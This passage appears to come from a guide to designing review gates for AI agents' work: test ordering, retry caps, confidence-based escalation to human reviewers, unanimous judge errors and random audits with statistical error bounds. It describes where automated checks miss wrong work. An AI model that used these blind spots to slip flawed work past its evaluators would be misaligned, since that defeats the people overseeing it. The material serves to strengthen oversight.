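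A team should be able to tell which kind of learning is happening by using the gate's log to sample accepted work from each round and having a person check it. If the feedback helps, the share of accepted work that is wrong should fall in later rounds. If that share rises, the team should lower the cap on attempts or send anything accepted after the first round to a person.

### Cheap checks first

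If each stage would give the same verdict whatever came before it, the order of the stages affects only how many fixes each one has to check. In the chain above, the tests run first and leave 79 of the 100 fixes for the evaluator, which leaves 64 for the person. If the person went first, they would have to read all 100. Wang and colleagues also consider tests better than model judges for any requirement the tests cover, so running tests first rarely reduces accuracy.

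A gate should also stop retrying once it accepts an attempt. On programming contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted attempt solved as many tasks as spending the whole budget and cost 5–25% less. How strict the evaluator should be depends on the number of attempts. For the coding agent on SWE-bench, Iyengar's planning method used no LLM verifier with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one with four or more, because later attempts can make up for correct work that the verifier rejects. The method aims to solve as many issues as possible and treats a wrong patch as no worse than an unfinished one, so a team fixing a security hole should be stricter from the start.

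### Sending doubtful cases to people

Human review costs more than any other stage, so a designer may want to reserve it for cases that the evaluators can't judge confidently. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) attaches a statistical guarantee to such a rule. A cheap model first judges which of two answers is better, and if its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. A completion gate could send those cases to a person.

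A model's own statement of confidence turned out to be a poor guide. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and measure how far its answers agree. They set the thresholds on a calibration set of about 500 cases with human verdicts. Starting with the strictest threshold, they relax it step by step for as long as the upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate stays below a chosen level α. The result is that

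Pr(the judge agrees with people | the judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α,

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration cases.

On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement and δ at 10%, the system gave verdicts on 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 judging every case agreed with people only about 78% of the time. The price depended on how often the system prompted each judge:

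| Target | Prompts per judge | Cases with a verdict | Model cost (one GPT-4 verdict on every case = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 1 | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| **85%** | 1 | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| **85%** | 5 | 63.2% | 2.85 |

These costs don't include having people judge the remaining cases, which would probably be the largest expense for code review.

The guarantee depends on calibration cases that resemble the cases the system will judge later. It still held when Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others. It is less likely to hold for retries, because third attempts come mostly from hard tasks, and thresholds set on first attempts may not suit them.

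Agreement is also the wrong target for a gate, because a gate that accepts everything matches a perfect reviewer's decision whenever the work is correct. A team could instead use the same procedure to limit the share of accepted work that is incorrect.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies escalation to finished agent work. Agents read patient records, answer questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and state their confidence in each answer. The researchers choose the rule that meets a reliability target with the least clinician review, then test it on new cases. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Reaching 76% required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. When two agents are equally accurate, the one whose low-confidence answers are more often wrong needs less human review.

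The saving also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If cases were assigned to people at random, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would raise the expected accuracy on each case taken from such an agent by about 17 percentage points, and one who is right 80% of the time would raise it by about 7. The weaker reviewer would have to see more than twice as many cases for the same gain.

### Errors that nobody doubts

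An escalation rule can't catch a mistake that every evaluator makes with confidence. If people reviewed every item on which Kohli's nine judges split, they would read 681 of 1,000 items and could correct about 251 errors. They would not see another 29 errors among the 319 items on which the judges were unanimous.

Most judges on a panel often accept the same wrong answer. In the maths data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. The criteria for the login fix never mention blank passwords, so three evaluators could all approve code that accepts one. Because they agreed, the fix would not go to the human reviewer, the only person likely to notice the problem.

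### Random audits of accepted work

A random audit can find these errors because it doesn't depend on anyone doubting the work. A person picks accepted fixes at random and checks them thoroughly, without seeing the earlier verdicts. If a share *q* of accepted fixes is wrong, the chance that 100 randomly chosen fixes are all right is (1 − *q*)<sup>100</sup>, which is just under 5% when *q* = 3%. An audit that finds no errors in 100 fixes therefore gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, with 95% confidence.

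| Items audited | Errors found | Upper limit on the wrong share (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| **30** | 0 | 9.5% |
| **100** | 0 | 3.0% |
| **100** | 1 | 4.7% |
| **100** | 2 | 6.2% |
| **300** | 0 | 1.0% |

Jung and colleagues set their thresholds with the same kind of exact limit. The limit hardly depends on how much work the gate accepts. For a company that accepts 10,000 changes a month, 100 audits are 1% of the volume, far less than the 30–40% that clinicians would have to review in Chatrath and colleagues' study. An audit only measures errors, though, and nearly all the wrong changes outside the sample still reach customers.

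All these limits assume that the auditor recognises every wrong item. If the auditor notices only half of them, a clean audit of 100 items bounds the error rate at about 6%. A team can estimate the share the auditor notices by planting known faults among the audited items.

A clean audit is also weak evidence about small groups within the sample. In the retry example with three attempts allowed, only about 10 of 100 audited items would come from the third attempt. Even if all 10 were right, up to 26% of third-attempt work could still be wrong, so the team should sample later attempts separately.

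A clean audit of 100 accepted fixes doesn't prove that the gate works, because a worker that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of passing that audit without a gate. To learn what the gate contributes, the team must also audit some rejected work, which shows how many good fixes the gate wrongly rejects.

A small team may need months to collect 100 accepted fixes, and the provider may replace the worker's model before then. The audit would then describe the old model. The maintainer could get an estimate sooner by having the new model fix past login bugs again and auditing the fixes the gate accepts.
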